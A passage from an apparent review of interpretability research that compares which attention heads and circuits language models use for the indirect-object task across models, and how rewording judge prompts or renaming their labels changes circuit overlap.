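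Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others, and the distance between two languages' circuits rose with the distance between their grammars (correlation 0.83). The trend also appeared in Gemma 2 2B. But four languages give only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them, so Franco and colleagues call this result suggestive.

### The same task in different models

GPT-2 and Pythia evidently respond to different features of an IOI prompt. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, asked whether the same types of head contribute most to IOI in three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Xu chose heads by what they attend to (previous-token heads, for example, attend to the token just before the current one), replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in IOI accuracy.

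| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |

A different group of heads matters most in each model. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered OLMo's score by an average of 7 points and OLMoE's by less than one, so the largest losses are not just the general effect of removing heads.

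The contrast may still be less sharp than the table suggests. Pythia's previous-token heads are in early layers, and many later heads probably rely on them, so the 82-point loss doesn't show that the early heads determine which name the model predicts. Removing Pythia's name movers alone did no harm, but removing them together with the inhibition heads cut accuracy to 38% and made the model prefer the wrong name. Pythia seems to have the classic late-layer mechanism too, with each group partly compensating when the other is removed. Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name on only 57% of these prompts. This is surprising because researchers first worked out the IOI circuit in that model, so the prompts may be unusually hard for it.

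Xu extended the comparison to three more tasks and concluded that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same leading heads with a similar effect. Requiring a similar effect makes this conclusion easier to reach, because two combinations with the same leading heads still count as different if the effects differ in size. In OLMoE, the previous-token heads lead on three of the four tasks.

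### The task or its surface form

If a prompt's surface form largely determined which circuit a model uses, rewording an instruction should change the circuit a great deal. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using models that rate text from 1 to 5. They reworded the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to a request to rate its grammatical acceptability. In another version, they also renamed the prompt's field labels, so that "Sentence:" became "Input:". The table gives the Jaccard index between the top 100 edges of each new circuit and those of the original, next to the index for circuits from two halves of the same data.

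| Model and judgement | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, grammar | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, similarity of two sentences | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, whether one sentence implies another | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B, grammar | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B, similarity of two sentences | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B, whether one sentence implies another | 65% | 54% | 43% |

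On average, rewording the instruction (62%) changed the circuit about as much as using different examples (65%). The individual rows vary widely, and halving the data makes the first column noisier than it would be with full datasets. Renaming the labels had a clearer effect, lowering the average to 42%.

These results are compatible with the template effects because the studies changed different things. Swapping the order of two names, asking about the eighth box or adding digits to a number changes the material the model works on, and so which cues lead to the answer, whereas rewording an instruction leaves that material the same. Renaming labels falls in between, since the labels may help the model locate the text it has to judge. Pythia 160M doesn't fit this explanation well, because its IOI circuits changed with the wording, but it is a very small model.

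In Feldhus and colleagues' data, the edges of circuits for two different judgements, such as grammar and sentence similarity, overlapped by 24% to 49%. When the judgement stayed the same and only the labels were renamed, the overlap was 32% to 50%. So among these closely related tasks, renaming a few field labels changed the edges nearly as much as changing the task did. The components changed less, with 51% to 66% in common after the relabelling.

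The requested form of the answer also affects which circuit the model uses. Researchers compared the circuits Gemma 3 12B uses to rate a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5 and to judge it with a category label. Of the 17 attention heads they analyzed, 3 took part in both tasks, 9 only in the rating and 5 only in the labelling. They call the shared part an evaluator and the rest formatters.

If the shared part carries the judgement, copying its activations from a prompt that received a top rating should change a "no" to a "yes" in the other format. In Qwen2.5 7B, this worked at least 99% of the time on four of the five kinds of judgement. In the other four models, it changed at most 4.2% of the verdicts on whether one sentence implies another. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to the formatters, which have to choose among three labels on that task. They acknowledge that the supposedly shared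 activations may instead be specific to the format, in which case the model would be using the same components to do different things in each format.
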